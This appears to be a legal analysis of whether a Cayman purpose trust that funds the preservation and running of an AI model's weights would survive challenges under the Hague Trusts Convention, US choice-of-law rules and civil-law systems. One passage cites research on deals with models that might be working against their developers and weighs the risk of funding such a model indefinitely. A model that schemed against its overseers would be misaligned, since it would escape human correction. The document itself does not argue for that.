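A company settlor has no spouse or heirs, so the first three subjects are unlikely to come up. Title and insolvency are more serious risks, and both depend heavily on the law of the country concerned.

The new owners would struggle to use Article 15 themselves. It mostly protects particular people, who can choose not to rely on it; von Overbeck gives the example of heirs who waive their guaranteed share. The new owners control the settlor, which is neither its own creditor nor an innocent third party.

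They might instead look for a mandatory rule of company law that stops a company from giving away its money. Germany proposed adding company law to the list in Article 15, and the conference rejected the proposal. The rejection helps the trustee but does not settle the matter, because the German delegation was mainly worried about sole traders who might use a trust to escape personal liability, and the list is only a set of examples. Von Overbeck concedes that a hostile judge could always find something in Article 15 to defeat a trust.

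When Article 15 prevents recognition, the court must still try to achieve the trust's purpose "by other means". Von Overbeck describes this duty as an appeal to the court's goodwill rather than a strict legal rule. It applies only to refusals under Article 15, so a judge who refuses a trust under Article 13 has no such duty.

It is also hard to see what the other means would be for a model. The solution in *Harrison* would not work, because a model cannot receive a gift. A judge could treat the arrangement as a contract in which the trustee promised the developer to keep the model running. But the developer could release the trustee from that promise, and the developer's new owners would make it do so. Such a contract would achieve the trust's objects only if someone outside the developer's control could enforce it.

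### Overriding rules and public policy

Article 16 preserves the forum's overriding mandatory rules, which apply to a case whatever law the usual choice-of-law rules select. Von Overbeck's examples include laws that protect cultural heritage, public health, workers and vital economic interests, and the French delegation asked him to add currency controls. The parties cannot agree to waive these rules, because they protect the public. Von Overbeck assumes that national courts would apply them even without Article 16.

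For the AI trust, such a rule might forbid the export of model weights or require operators to shut down models that fail a safety test. A country could enforce a rule like this against the trustee without deciding that the trust was invalid. The trustee would still hold the money, but might be unable to spend it on running the model there.

Countries that have trusts can use Article 16 as well. Von Overbeck mentions the rule against perpetuities, a common-law rule that limits how long a settlor can tie up property. If a court in a Convention country treated its own version of the rule as overriding, it could apply that version to a Cayman trust meant to last indefinitely. This could be a problem for a fund that may have to stay invested for decades.

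The second paragraph of Article 16 lets a court, in exceptional circumstances, give effect to the overriding rules of a third country with a sufficiently close connection to the case. The delegates first rejected this idea by a clear majority, but Finland, France, Switzerland and the United States then proposed a new text, which passed with three-fifths of the vote. A country can opt out of the paragraph by reservation, as Luxembourg's ratification bill proposed to do. The British statute omits it. Thévenoz advised Switzerland to keep it because Swiss law already allowed courts to take such rules into account. A Zurich court could therefore consider a German or American law on AI, but only if that law was meant to apply to a trust like this one.

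Article 18 is the public-policy exception found in most Hague conventions. A court may disregard the Convention where applying it would be "manifestly incompatible with public policy". The policy is the forum's own, and "manifestly" makes the test hard to meet, so a judge should still recognise a trust that merely seems odd or wasteful. Judges who dislike a trust often have a narrower ground, such as the finding of a sham in the *Rey* case.

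### American laws on AI personhood

The new owners would probably argue that a trust for an AI model gives the model the benefits of owning property, and that public policy forbids this. Their best evidence comes from the United States. In *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), Alexander and Caviola count bills against AI personhood in 12 states since 2022. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed one.

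Idaho's statute came first, in 2022. It provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood" (quoted in Liebman 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). It does not mention property or trusts. A second sentence preserves the status of corporations and other entities that Idaho already recognised. The sponsor added it after her first draft turned out to threaten the personhood of corporations, which are arguably inanimate objects, and of humans, who are animals.

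Utah followed in 2024 with a more precise law. Under the Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" artificial intelligence or ten other categories, including land, plants and the weather. Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101* (2026) shows that "governmental entity" includes a court, so the ban applies directly to judges. The chapter published by the Utah Legislature (2024) defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of any other person, which covers the limited personhood of companies as well as that of humans.

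The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged the law in the Utah courts, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

North Dakota's law is not really a ban, although Alexander and Caviola describe all four laws that way. The 2023 bill originally denied AI personhood "or any right personhood entails", but Liebman explains that legislators removed the prohibition before passing it and left only a general definition of "person" for reading the state's statutes. Tennessee's law, passed in April 2026, also uses a definition, which excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's summary, *HB 849* (2025). The sponsors were worried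 about robot chief executives and chatbots standing for election, according to the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

Ohio's pending bill, the General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would go much further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them any form of legal personhood, and provide that no AI system may count as an entity "capable of owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property". The next subsection is more dangerous for a trust because it would attribute all assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with an AI system" to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system. The bill was still in a House committee, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page.

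Other states have considered similar measures. Missouri's *HB 1769* would exclude AI from the definition of "person" and declare it non-sentient. The Regulatory Review reports that Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. In Kentucky, a Democratic representative announced a bill in September to stop anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

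None of these laws binds a Swiss judge. They could matter under the second paragraph of Article 16, but the developer is connected with Delaware and California, which are not among the four states. Delaware may even be moving in the opposite direction. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) reports that it is exploring a company-like entity that an AI agent would run entirely by itself. Utah's law would be a poor candidate even for a Utah developer, because it restricts Utah's own public bodies and does not apply to a Cayman trustee.

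### Does a purpose trust evade these laws?

The evasion argument is that if a state forbids AI systems from owning property, a developer should not be able to reach the same result by giving the property to a trustee. The model gets US$100 million that nobody else may spend, and an enforcer with a beneficiary's powers to protect it, so it lacks only the title of owner. Hoel and Aguirre warn that society could grant AI systems personhood "either directly or by proxy" without enough thought. They argue that almost any rights for AI would start a slide towards human disempowerment. Their discussion of proxies concerns companies run by machines, but an opponent could easily apply it to the trust.

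The trustee replies that the model owns nothing. The trust company holds title to all the assets, signs the contracts and answers for them in court. The model cannot sue the trustee, sell shares or decide how to spend the trust's money, and it does not hold the enforcer's powers. Like the mare in the 1842 English case, it has no rights against anyone.

This reply fits the wording of the laws. A Utah court that recognised the trust would recognise the rights and obligations of a trust company and an enforcer, which the statute does not forbid. Idaho's law denies personhood to nonhuman animals and AI in the same sentence. Liebman notes that animals can benefit from property held in trust without being legal persons. He draws on the legal scholar Visa Kurki, who treats personhood as a cluster of rights, duties and legal powers. A being can have some of these without having enough to be a person.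 By the same reasoning, a trust for an AI model should not make the model a person.

Legislators' reasons for passing these laws also matter. News From The States' *What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* quotes the sponsor as wanting courts to be clear that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". A purpose trust adds a company that controls the servers and that a victim can sue, and it does not let anyone blame the machine. Common-law delegates at the Hague conference told the Germans that a trustee is liable for its own acts with all its personal assets, though this reassures a victim only if the trustee has substantial assets.

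Idaho's law is even weaker evidence of public policy on AI. Its sponsor told senators that the farming industry had raised the issue with her because it worried about animal personhood. When a House committee asked whether personhood claims had caused trouble in Idaho, she said no and called the bill "proactive".

The reply's limits depend on the deed. If the trustee had to follow the model's instructions, a court could reasonably conclude that the model controlled the money, and Ohio's bill covers control as well as ownership. The same would be true if the deed made another copy of the model the enforcer. A trust "for whatever the model wants" would look much more like a trust with an AI beneficiary than a trust for preserving weights does. A deed that leaves every decision to human officers of the trust company is consistent with Hoel and Aguirre's recommendation that natural persons control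 AI systems.

Ohio's proposed attribution rule would cause difficulty even for a carefully drafted deed. The AI trust's assets are plainly "associated with" a model. The new owners would argue that the assets belong to the developer because it is responsible for developing the model. The trustee would answer that it keeps the assets because it now operates the model. Both readings are possible, since the bill lists development, deployment and operation without ranking them. The trustee's reading seems better, because the bill is meant to ensure that a person is legally responsible for each AI system, and returning trust money to a settlor does not serve that purpose. But a developer with assets in Ohio should not rely on this argument if the bill passes.

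Two other policy objections are stronger than the one about personhood. The first concerns people harmed by the developer's products. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) presents a paper in which Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, analyses AI personhood as a way of separating assets and limiting liability. Zucca worries that owners could split their business among many AI entities with little money in each, leaving victims with nobody worth suing. A trust can separate assets without making the model a person, and US$100 million in a Cayman fund is no longer in the developer's own accounts when victims sue. But ordinary trusts also separate assets, and Article 11 of the Convention requires courts to respect that. If the developer set up the trust to cheat its creditors, they have remedies for that wrong and do not need a general ban on trusts for AI models.

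The more serious objection is about safety. Stastny and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed their deals for models that might be working against their developers. A trust that must keep such a model running, whatever anyone later learns about it, could commit US$100 million to something dangerous. A judge who believed that could reasonably refuse recognition under Article 18 without relying on any theory of personhood. Storing the weights securely is much less dangerous than running the model, so the developer can draft the deed to require secure storage in all cases and allow the trustee to run the model only where the law permits it and an independent safety review has approved it. The model would get a weaker promise, but a court would have much less reason to refuse recognition.

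## Recognition in common-law countries and the United States

A Swiss judge may hesitate over the AI trust because Swiss law has no trusts of its own. English courts have long dealt with trusts but hold most trusts for private purposes void, which would give an English judge a different reason to hesitate. The Convention has the force of law in England, but no English decision settles whether a court there must recognise a foreign purpose trust that would fail under English law.

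Braydon Heape's *Non charitable purpose trusts in the Channel Islands* (2008) described the question as unresolved, and it seems to remain so. Ogier's *STARs align* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, refers to foreign courts' recognition of Cayman STAR trusts but cites no decision that granted it. The briefing mentions a dispute in Hong Kong, but that case concerns the validity of a transfer of assets into a STAR trust, an issue that Article 4 excludes from the Convention.

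The textbook *Trusts* (2025) refers readers to British cases because Canada lacks authority of its own on the Convention. In 2001, Catherine Brown asked whether Canadian tax authorities and courts would accept a foreign purpose trust as valid, but left the question open. The tax lawyer Joel Nitikman took it up in an article on the Tax Court of Canada, adding that Article 19 of the Convention deals separately with fiscal matters. A tax authority may therefore be able to challenge the AI trust even where the Convention protects it against everyone else.

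### The argument for recognition in England

Arguments about recognition start from the text of the Convention, the subject of Jonathan Harris's monograph *The Hague Trusts Convention* (2002). Articles 2, 6 and 11 support recognizing the AI trust, and only the chosen law, not English law, has to provide for this category of trust.

Only Article 13 lets a court refuse to recognise a trust because a country's law lacks that category of trust, and the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987* omits Article 13. The new owners would have to rely on Article 18 instead, and show that applying Cayman law is manifestly incompatible with English public policy. If the absence of such trusts from English law were enough, Article 18 would restore the ground for refusal that Parliament left out. That reading would also make the Convention useless in a country like Switzerland, whose own law has no trusts.

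The other main argument is that a statutory enforcer answers the old English objection. In *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952), Mr Justice Roxburgh struck down a trust of shares in The Observer Limited. Nobody had standing to enforce its purposes, which included good understanding between nations and the independence and integrity of newspapers. Cayman law gives the AI trust's enforcer standing, so the enforcer could demand accounts and ask an English court for an order against the trustee.

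Heape also discusses David Hayton's argument that courts should look to the settlor's intention when deciding whether an enforcer has standing. A developer that appoints an enforcer plainly intends the enforcer to sue. Heape finds Hayton's argument persuasive in principle but expects judges to care just as much about whether the enforcer has any real motive to act.

### The argument against

Paul Matthews thinks the answer is usually no. In a 1997 article on the Cayman regime, which Heape quotes, he wrote that "one cannot seriously imagine" a trustee suing an enforcer for failing to sue the trustee. Antony Duckworth contributed to the same debate with his 1999 article *Star Wars: Smiting the Bull*.

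Heape compares the enforcer to a company's auditor, since a company is unlikely to remove an auditor for being too lenient with it. He would make enforcers rotate after a fixed period, as many countries do with auditors. The AI trust could adopt this without any change to Cayman or Jersey law, because its deed could limit each enforcer to, say, five years and let an outside body choose the next one.

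An enforcer satisfies the beneficiary principle if the principle only ensures that somebody can enforce a trust. The new owners' better argument is that the principle is also a policy against tying up property for aims that benefit nobody in particular. An enforcer makes that problem worse by ensuring that the trustee keeps spending the money on those aims.

Hayton, in *STAR trusts*, accepted a limited version of this argument soon after Cayman passed its law. He considered an English settlor who puts English land into trust for English beneficiaries and chooses Cayman law in order to create a purpose trust or a perpetual trust. He thought an English court would clearly refuse recognition under Article 18 and hold the trust void. In his view, the result should be the same for other kinds of English property, and also if the settlor first transfers the property to a Cayman company and then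 puts that company's shares into the trust.

Hayton reached the opposite result for an English settlor with US$10 million in a Cayman bank account. If the settlor transfers that money to Cayman trustees, and they buy a Cayman company that happens to acquire English land or shares, "no problem should arise". So Hayton objects to English people using Cayman law to escape English rules over English property, rather than to every foreign purpose trust connected with England.

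The AI trust is on the safe side of this line because the settlor is American and none of the original assets were in England. If the trustee later moved the servers from Germany to a data centre near London, they would resemble the English assets that Hayton's Cayman trustees buy. A London developer that put its own English servers into the trust would be much closer to his forbidden case. It could try sending cash to Cayman for the trustee to buy the servers, but the distinction is then slight, and a judge who took the policy seriously might well ask where the cash was held shortly before the transfer.

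### Who owns the money if nobody benefits

English judges may also ask who has the beneficial interest, the right to enjoy the property as opposed to bare legal title. Hayton noticed that the 1997 Cayman law did not expressly specify this. The law applied ordinary trust law wherever it made no special provision, so a court could find a resulting trust. Under a resulting trust, the trustee holds the property for the settlor because the settlor never effectively gave away the benefit of it. The new owners would then win, since they control the settlor.

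Hayton hoped that courts would instead treat the trustee as full owner, subject to its duties. His best evidence was the Cayman rule that a trustee can be guilty of stealing the fund, which would be unnecessary unless the trustee otherwise owned it. English law already accepts this kind of ownership for executors, who own a dead person's estate until they have finished administering it. Hayton thought the same was probably true of charitable trustees. He called such ownership an "anomalous necessity" for purpose trusts.

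Hayton was far more critical of STAR trusts for people. He thought a court should find a resulting trust if a settlor wants to benefit a family but gives no family member any right to enforce the trust. The wording of the AI trust could invite the same objection if the developer named the model as a beneficiary, with the enforcer acting on its behalf. Naming the model would also gain nothing, since it could not enforce the trust anyway.

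Hayton doubted that "holding the shares of a company" counts as a purpose, because holding an asset is a means to some further end. A deed that required the trustee only to hold the weights might fail for the same reason. The example deed is less likely to fail on this ground because it requires the trustee to preserve the weights and to spend money on running the model.

On balance, an English court should recognise this AI trust. The text of the Convention favours recognition, the enforcer removes the practical objection, and no English settlor is escaping English rules. But this is a prediction, because no appeal court has decided the question, and a trustee with a choice would do well to avoid litigating it first.

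### How American courts choose the law

The United States has signed but not ratified the Convention, so an American judge applies a state's choice-of-law rules. Niles-Weed and Sitkoff (2026), in *It's 10 PM, Do You Know Where Your Trust Is Sited?*, find broad agreement that these rules are outdated, but not on what went wrong or how to fix it.

Many courts start from the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers. It is not legislation, but courts often follow it. Section 270 deals with trusts of movable property that a settlor creates during life. Such a trust is valid if it satisfies the law the settlor chose, subject to two conditions:

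- The chosen state must have a substantial relation to the trust.
- Applying its law must not violate a strong public policy of the state most closely related to the trust on the point in dispute.

If the settlor chose no law, or the choice fails, the law of the most closely related state applies.

Section 278 gives the settlor much less freedom over land, because the trust's validity depends on the law that courts where the land lies would apply. In *United States v. Huckaby*, a March 2026 decision covered in WealthCounsel's *Current Developments May 2026 Review* (2026), a federal court in California used a neighbouring section in the same way, applying California law to decide whether creditors could reach California land held in a trust.

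Servers, shares and cash are movable, so section 270 covers the AI trust as it stands. If the trustee bought a building in California to house the servers, section 278 would cover the building. The usual way to avoid this is for a company to buy the building and for the trust to hold the company's shares.

The Uniform Law Commission's *Conflict of Laws in Trusts and Estates Act* (2026) would keep the two conditions but spell them out, and would drop the separate rule for land. The Commission, which writes model statutes for the states, approved the act in July 2026, according to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026). The act has no force in a state until the state's legislature passes it.

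Under the draft of 29 May 2026, a state has a substantial relation to the trust if it is the principal place of administration, the settlor's domicile, a trustee's domicile or place of business, or the domicile of an affected beneficiary. The draft counts a foreign territory with its own trust law as a state. Cayman meets the test on two grounds, because the trustee is based there and the trust is administered there.

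### When public policy defeats the chosen law

Under Article 18 of the Convention, a court considers the public policy of its own country. The American exception instead protects the public policy of the state most closely connected to the trust, which may not be the state where the court sits. A California judge therefore has to identify that state before considering whether the trust conflicts with California's public policy.

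The draft act lists seven matters to weigh. Here is how they apply to the AI trust:

| Factor | Where it points |
|---|---|
| Principal place of administration | Cayman Islands |
| Location and nature of the property | Mostly Switzerland and Germany |
| Settlor's domicile | Delaware or California |
| Trustee's domicile or place of business | Cayman Islands |
| Domicile of affected beneficiaries | None |
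| Justifiable expectations of interested parties | Cayman Islands, probably |
| Policies of trust law and other relevant law | Upholding the trust, if possible |

This test is much more favorable to the trust than the one under Article 13, which ignores the place of administration and the trustee's residence. According to the Uniform Law Commission's notes, the state with the most significant connection is very often the place of administration. If a judge finds that Cayman has the most significant connection, the exception cannot apply, because Cayman law does not violate Cayman's own public policy.

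According to the notes, however, courts should disregard expectations that somebody formed in order to manufacture a connection. The new owners would argue that a developer run from California went to Cayman to manufacture one. The trustee could answer that a real trust company does real work there, but that answer is weaker if the company merely forwards instructions from San Francisco.

New York's highest court dealt with a similar problem in *Hutchinson v. Ross* (1933). A settlor from Quebec had created a trust that was invalid under Quebec law but valid under New York law. The court upheld it because the assets were in New York and the trustee administered them there. The AI trust has only one of these advantages, because its trustee administers it in Cayman but just US$15 million of its assets are there.

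Even if the judge decides that California has the closest connection, the new owners must still show that California has a *strong* public policy against the trust. Judge Posner remarked in a 1999 case that a difference between two laws cannot be enough, since courts would then always apply their own. The draft's notes favor Judge Cardozo's test from 1918, which requires a violation of "some fundamental principle of justice", a prevalent conception of good morals or a deep-rooted tradition. The recent cases the notes cite, such as *In re Huber* (2013), tend to involve creditors or spouses whom a trust would leave unpaid. The settlor's new owners are in a much less sympathetic position because they are asking to undo the settlor's own gift.

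Courts also regularly apply a trust's chosen law in routine disputes. In *Stiny Trusts v. Robins*, decided in February 2026, the chosen law of an ordinary California trust governed the trustee relationship in federal litigation outside California, as the Beverly Hills Bar Association's *April 2026 Legal Updates* (2026) explains.

### The Uniform Trust Code

Many states have replaced part of this case law with the Uniform Trust Code, another of the Commission's model statutes. Galligan's *The Hague Convention on Trusts and the Uniform Trust Code* (2016) reports that at least 30 states and the District of Columbia had adopted most of it. Its list does not include California or Delaware. The Code would matter to the AI trust if, say, the trustee moved the servers to Virginia.

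Section 107 gives effect to the settlor's choice of law on the meaning and effect of the trust's terms. It has the same exception for a strong public policy of the most closely related jurisdiction, and Virginia enacted it in that form as *§ 64.2-705. Governing law* of the Code of Virginia. Section 403, which is more permissive, treats a trust made during the settlor's life as validly created if its creation complied with the law of any one of several places, including where the settlor signed the deed, where a trustee had a place of business, and where any trust property was located. A trust whose creation complied with Cayman law is therefore validly created under section 403 if it had a Cayman trustee or a single Cayman bank account.

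Galligan reads section 403 as covering validity in general, so that a settlor can choose almost any law by travelling to sign the trust where that law applies. The Uniform Law Commission's notes cite the section mainly for formalities such as signatures. On that narrower reading, the developer's Cayman deed would count as properly executed, but a Virginia judge would still have to decide whether a trust may serve such a purpose forever.

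That question matters because section 409 allows trusts for non-charitable purposes but limits their enforcement to 21 years. The public policy of a state with this section is therefore opposed, at most, to long purpose trusts, and the new owners could not plausibly argue that it forbids the AI trust altogether.

States vary considerably in how they have adopted the Code. Florida requires a trust to be valid where the settlor signed it or was domiciled, and Maryland and Massachusetts declined to adopt section 107. By contrast, Galligan reports that Utah enforces a term that makes a valid foreign trust perpetual unless Utah law expressly prohibits it. Utah may thus be one of the easier places to defend a perpetual trust, even though its AI personhood law is the one the new owners would most like to cite.

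### The AI trust in year 22

California has a similar limit. Under section 15211 of its Probate Code, a trustee may perform a trust for a lawful non-charitable purpose for only 21 years, even if the deed provides for longer. Section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code has no such limit, and Delaware has abolished the rule against perpetuities for personal property in trusts. Legislatures revise rules on trust duration fairly often, so a drafter should check the current wording of both sections.

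Suppose the developer signs the deed on 1 January 2027. Year 22 begins on 1 January 2048, and the result depends on which law governs how long the trust may last:

| Governing law | Position on 1 January 2048 |
|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | The trust continues |
| Delaware | The trust continues |
| California | The trustee must stop carrying out the purpose |
| A state with section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code | The enforcer can no longer enforce the trust |

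The trust's US$30 million of servers will be obsolete long before 2048, but it also holds US$70 million in other assets. If the trustee spends US$2 million a year and the investments only keep pace with inflation, 21 years of spending uses up US$42 million and leaves US$28 million in 2027 money. Under Cayman or Delaware law, the trustee could keep spending at that rate for another fourteen years.

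Under California law, the money would go to whoever the deed names as the final recipient. If the deed names nobody, the money and any copy of the weights that the trust owns would probably return to the developer under a resulting trust. The new owners could then delete the model. They might not need to sue for the property, since they could wait to receive it.

The developer can remove that incentive by naming someone else as the final recipient. Hayton notes that a STAR trust can end after a fixed period and pass its capital to a chosen person. Here the deed might send the money to an AI safety charity and the model's weights to a public archive if any court ends the trust early. The model would still lose its funding, but the developer's owners would gain nothing from ending the trust.

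California's 21-year limit would probably not apply to the Cayman trust, because the trust's only substantial link to the state is the developer's management there. The limit would be a serious threat if the trustee, the servers and the administration were all in California. Section 15211 overrides a longer period in the deed, which supports treating the limit as mandatory. On the other hand, California enforces purpose trusts for 21 years, so its courts could hardly find that enforcing one for longer offends good morals.

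Even if the new owners won this argument, they would get less than they wanted. The draft act's exception applies to "the matter at issue", and the draft allows different laws to govern different aspects of one trust. A court could therefore apply California law to the trust's duration and Cayman law to everything else. The trust would then run until the end of 2047.

If the choice of Cayman law failed for some other reason, the law of the settlor's domicile would apply under the draft. American courts have traditionally placed a corporation's domicile in its state of incorporation, so Delaware law would apply and there would be no 21-year limit. But the exception for strong public policy also applies to this fallback, so the fallback would not avoid California's limit if California were the most closely connected state and its limit counted as strong policy.

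A trustee under California law could not safely avoid the 21-year limit by moving to Delaware in year 20. In a 2013 case about the Peierls family's trusts, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the law governing a trust's *administration* can change when a successor trustee takes over in another state. But the draft act treats duration as a matter of *validity*, and the law governing validity does not change with the trustee. A developer that wants a trust to last more than 21 years should create it under a law that allows this.

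### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, an AI developer, already uses a Delaware trust in its governance. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a "purpose trust" under the state's common law, with the same purpose as the company, which is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity". The trustees have no financial stake in the company, choose their own successors, and will eventually elect a majority of the company's board. The trust was still operating in January 2026, when it appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, as a trustee (Anthropic, 2026).

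The trust shows that a leading developer and its lawyers were willing to rely on a Delaware purpose trust for something they considered important. It is weaker evidence about recognition abroad, because its main asset is stock in a Delaware company. Delaware law governs both the trust and the company, so neither depends on recognition by a foreign court, such as one in Switzerland or Germany.

Its purpose is also very different from the AI trust's. An English judge applying English law might find "the long-term benefit of humanity" as hard to supervise as the benevolence and liberality in *Morice*, unless it qualified as charitable. The AI trust's purpose of preserving one set of weights is much narrower, and a court can easily check whether the trustee has done it, but it is harder to present as a public good.

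Sufficiently large supermajorities of Anthropic's stockholders can change the company's trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, because the company regards the arrangement as an experiment. That is a sensible safeguard for a new way of governing a company, but it would be dangerous to copy in a trust set up to protect a promise made to a model. Anyone who bought enough of the developer's shares could cancel the promise, and no court would need to decide whether to recognise the trust.

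## Countries outside the Convention that have no such trust

Anthropic's trust can rely on Delaware law alone, but the AI trust has servers in Germany and shares in Saudi Arabia. No treaty requires judges in either country to accept the Cayman company as a trustee.

The European Union has common rules on which law governs contracts, torts and inheritance, but they leave trusts largely to national law. The Succession Regulation excludes the creation, operation and dissolution of trusts, as *Die kollisionsrechtliche Behandlung von trusts im Zusammenhang mit der EuErbVO* notes, and the regulations on contracts and torts have their own exclusions for trusts. Courts in Frankfurt and Paris may therefore treat the same trust differently.

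### Why many civil-law systems resist trusts

Most civil-law systems have a closed list of property rights. A person can own a house, have a right to live in it for life, or hold a mortgage over it, but two people cannot invent a new kind of property right in it. The law limits the types because property rights bind people who never agreed to them, such as later buyers. An English beneficiary's equitable ownership is usually not on the list.

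In these systems, each person also traditionally has a single estate, which French lawyers call a *patrimoine*. It contains everything the person owns and owes, and creditors can claim against everything the person owns. A bank that lends to a trust company would expect to be able to seize any of the company's assets. If the company could hold US$100 million that the bank could not seize, it would in effect have two estates.

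The closed list of property rights is less of an obstacle for a purpose trust than for a family trust. Nobody has equitable ownership of a purpose trust's fund, so a court would only have to accept the enforcer's power to recover property from third parties. The rule that each person has a single estate is a greater obstacle. A judge who refuses to accept that a trustee can have two estates can still place a family trust's assets in the beneficiary's estate. The AI trust has no beneficiary, so its assets must belong to either the trust company or the developer.

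Many civil-law countries have weakened the single-estate rule. *Trusts en France* (Bougartchev and Haeri, 2021) cites a French scheme that let sole traders keep their business assets separate from their personal ones. It argues that such exceptions have made the old objections to trusts obsolete and that France should ratify the Convention.

The law that governs a trust determines whether the trustee's own assets are safe from debts it incurs as trustee. HCCH's Note warns that some civil lawyers may assume those assets must be safe because the trust fund is separate. A trust company should check the governing law before it agrees to run an AI model, because people harmed by the model could bring claims against the company.

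### Civil-law countries with purpose trusts

A civil-law system can have purpose trusts. Quebec has a civil code, and Article 1260 of that code describes a trust as property that a settlor transfers to a separate patrimony and "appropriates to a particular purpose". Under Article 1261, as quoted in HCCH's survey, neither the settlor, the trustee nor any beneficiary has a property right in that patrimony. This avoids both objections. Quebec did not have to add a new right to its list of property rights, and the trustee's own estate remains whole because the trust property was never part of it.

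The purpose does not have to be charitable. Article 1268 allows a private trust for maintaining or preserving a thing, or for some other private purpose, and Article 1273 allows such a trust to last forever. A trust to preserve a set of model weights fits this wording well, although a court would have to decide whether weights count as a "thing".

Bahrain, another civil-law country, has a 2016 decree that allows trusts for non-charitable purposes, so long as the purpose "is not for the benefit only of the Trustee". Jersey's statute has the same phrase. Bahrain seems to have adopted an offshore trust law more or less directly, whereas Quebec redesigned the trust to fit its own concept of property.

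A statute can use the word "purpose" without allowing every kind of purpose trust. In the French *fiducie* and the Romanian *fiducia*, somebody manages assets for a specific purpose, but the definitions HCCH quotes also require one or more beneficiaries. The Czech code allows an owner to set property aside "for a particular purpose", and nobody owns the resulting fund. But section 1449 divides purposes into public and private, and a private trust must generally serve a person or a person's memory. A trust to preserve a model as a public resource might qualify as public, but a trust to keep a private promise to the model probably would not.

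### What a court may turn the trust into

A judge whose law has no trusts will usually look for the nearest domestic equivalent. Klette and Schüttpelz explain in *The taxation of trusts in Germany* that German civil law does not recognize trusts, so lawyers must reinterpret each one as the German institution closest to its intended effect. They list successive inheritance, a suspended or temporary inheritance, long-term execution of a will, and a usufruct, which is a right to use or draw income from someone else's property. Each of these requires either a person who has died or a living person who benefits. None of them fits the AI trust, because its settlor is a company and its object is a model.

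The court might treat the trustee as full owner. Swiss law does this with its own fiduciary contracts. HCCH quotes a Swiss Federal Supreme Court ruling that a fiduciary's creditors can seize the assets in its bankruptcy, even if the assets economically belong to someone else. If a German court treated the AI trust this way, the new owners could not get the servers back merely by arguing that the trust is void. But the trust company's creditors could take the servers, and the company could sell them. The purpose would not be legally binding, and the enforcer would have no property right to assert.

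If the court treats the deed as a contract, the developer's new owners could release the trustee from its promise unless the enforcer has its own contractual right. Section 328 of the German Civil Code allows a contract to give an outsider a direct right to performance, but the parties can reserve the power to cancel that right. The deed should therefore state that the enforcer has an independent right that the developer and the trustee cannot remove.

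Agency would be worse for the model. An agent manages property on behalf of a principal, who normally remains the owner and can end the arrangement. The developer would be the principal, so its new owners could dismiss the trust company and take back the assets. The German *Ermächtigungstreuhand* is a fiduciary arrangement of this kind, in which the settlor keeps ownership of the assets and only authorises someone else to manage them.

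Because the model cannot receive a gift, the court might treat the transfer as a gift to the trust company, on condition that it looks after the model. German law recognises conditional gifts, but the donor can usually enforce the condition and may be able to reclaim the gift if the recipient ignores it. The developer, as donor, would then have the enforcer's role. A trustee that met the condition would face little risk, but if it had to stop running the model for legal reasons, the new owners might claim the money back.

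A foundation is the closest match in function because it can serve a purpose without a beneficiary, but it usually needs some official act before it exists. An Austrian private foundation, for example, is created when it is entered in the commercial register. The AI trust has never registered as a foundation anywhere, and under Cayman law it is not a legal person. A court that classified it as an unregistered foundation might conclude that no foundation exists to own the assets, and return them to the developer.

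Common-law courts have the same difficulty with civil-law institutions. In *Sommerer*, the Tax Court of Canada treated an Austrian foundation as a trustee holding property for a family. According to a commentary that HCCH quotes, the Federal Court of Appeal doubted that a trust existed, because the foundation owned its property outright, as a company does.

The new owners gain most if the court finds an agency or an unregistered foundation, because the assets may then be theirs immediately. If the court finds that the trustee owns the assets outright, the new owners don't get them, but the model has no protection. A contract that gives the enforcer an independent right would come closest to what the developer promised, though it would not protect the servers from the trustee's creditors.

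### Belgium, Quebec, the Czech Republic and Romania

Some places outside the Convention avoid these problems because they have similar rules of their own. According to the HCCH, Belgium, Quebec, the Czech Republic and Romania recognise trusts in much the same way as countries that have joined.

Belgium has no trust of its own but is one of the easier places to defend the AI trust. Articles 122 to 125 of its Code of Private International Law cover trusts for a beneficiary or for a specified purpose, and let the settlor choose the governing law. The choice has no effect if every other significant element of the trust is in a country that does not have trusts. This exception is narrower than Article 13 of the Convention, which a judge can apply even when those elements are spread over several countries. The AI trust has a Cayman trustee and an American settlor, so the choice of Cayman law should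 stand. If it failed, the law of the place where the trustee was based at the start would apply, which is also Cayman law.

Articles 3107 and 3108 of Quebec's code follow the Convention closely. The settlor's choice of law governs unless the chosen law does not have the institution of the trust. If the choice fails, the court looks for the law most closely connected with the trust, using the same four factors as Article 7 of the Convention. Quebec has private purpose trusts itself, so the new owners could hardly argue that a Cayman purpose trust offends public policy there.

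The Czech and Romanian rules also begin with the settlor's choice, but the outcome is less certain. Section 73 of the Czech statute on private international law makes recognition depend on whether the foreign trust has the basic features of a Czech one. If a judge decided that benefiting a person is a basic feature of a private trust, the AI trust would not be recognised. The better view is that the basic features are the separate fund and the trustee's duty to administer it, and the AI trust has both. The Romanian rules concern the *fiducia*, which needs a beneficiary. The trustee would have to persuade the court that they extend to a foreign trust without one.

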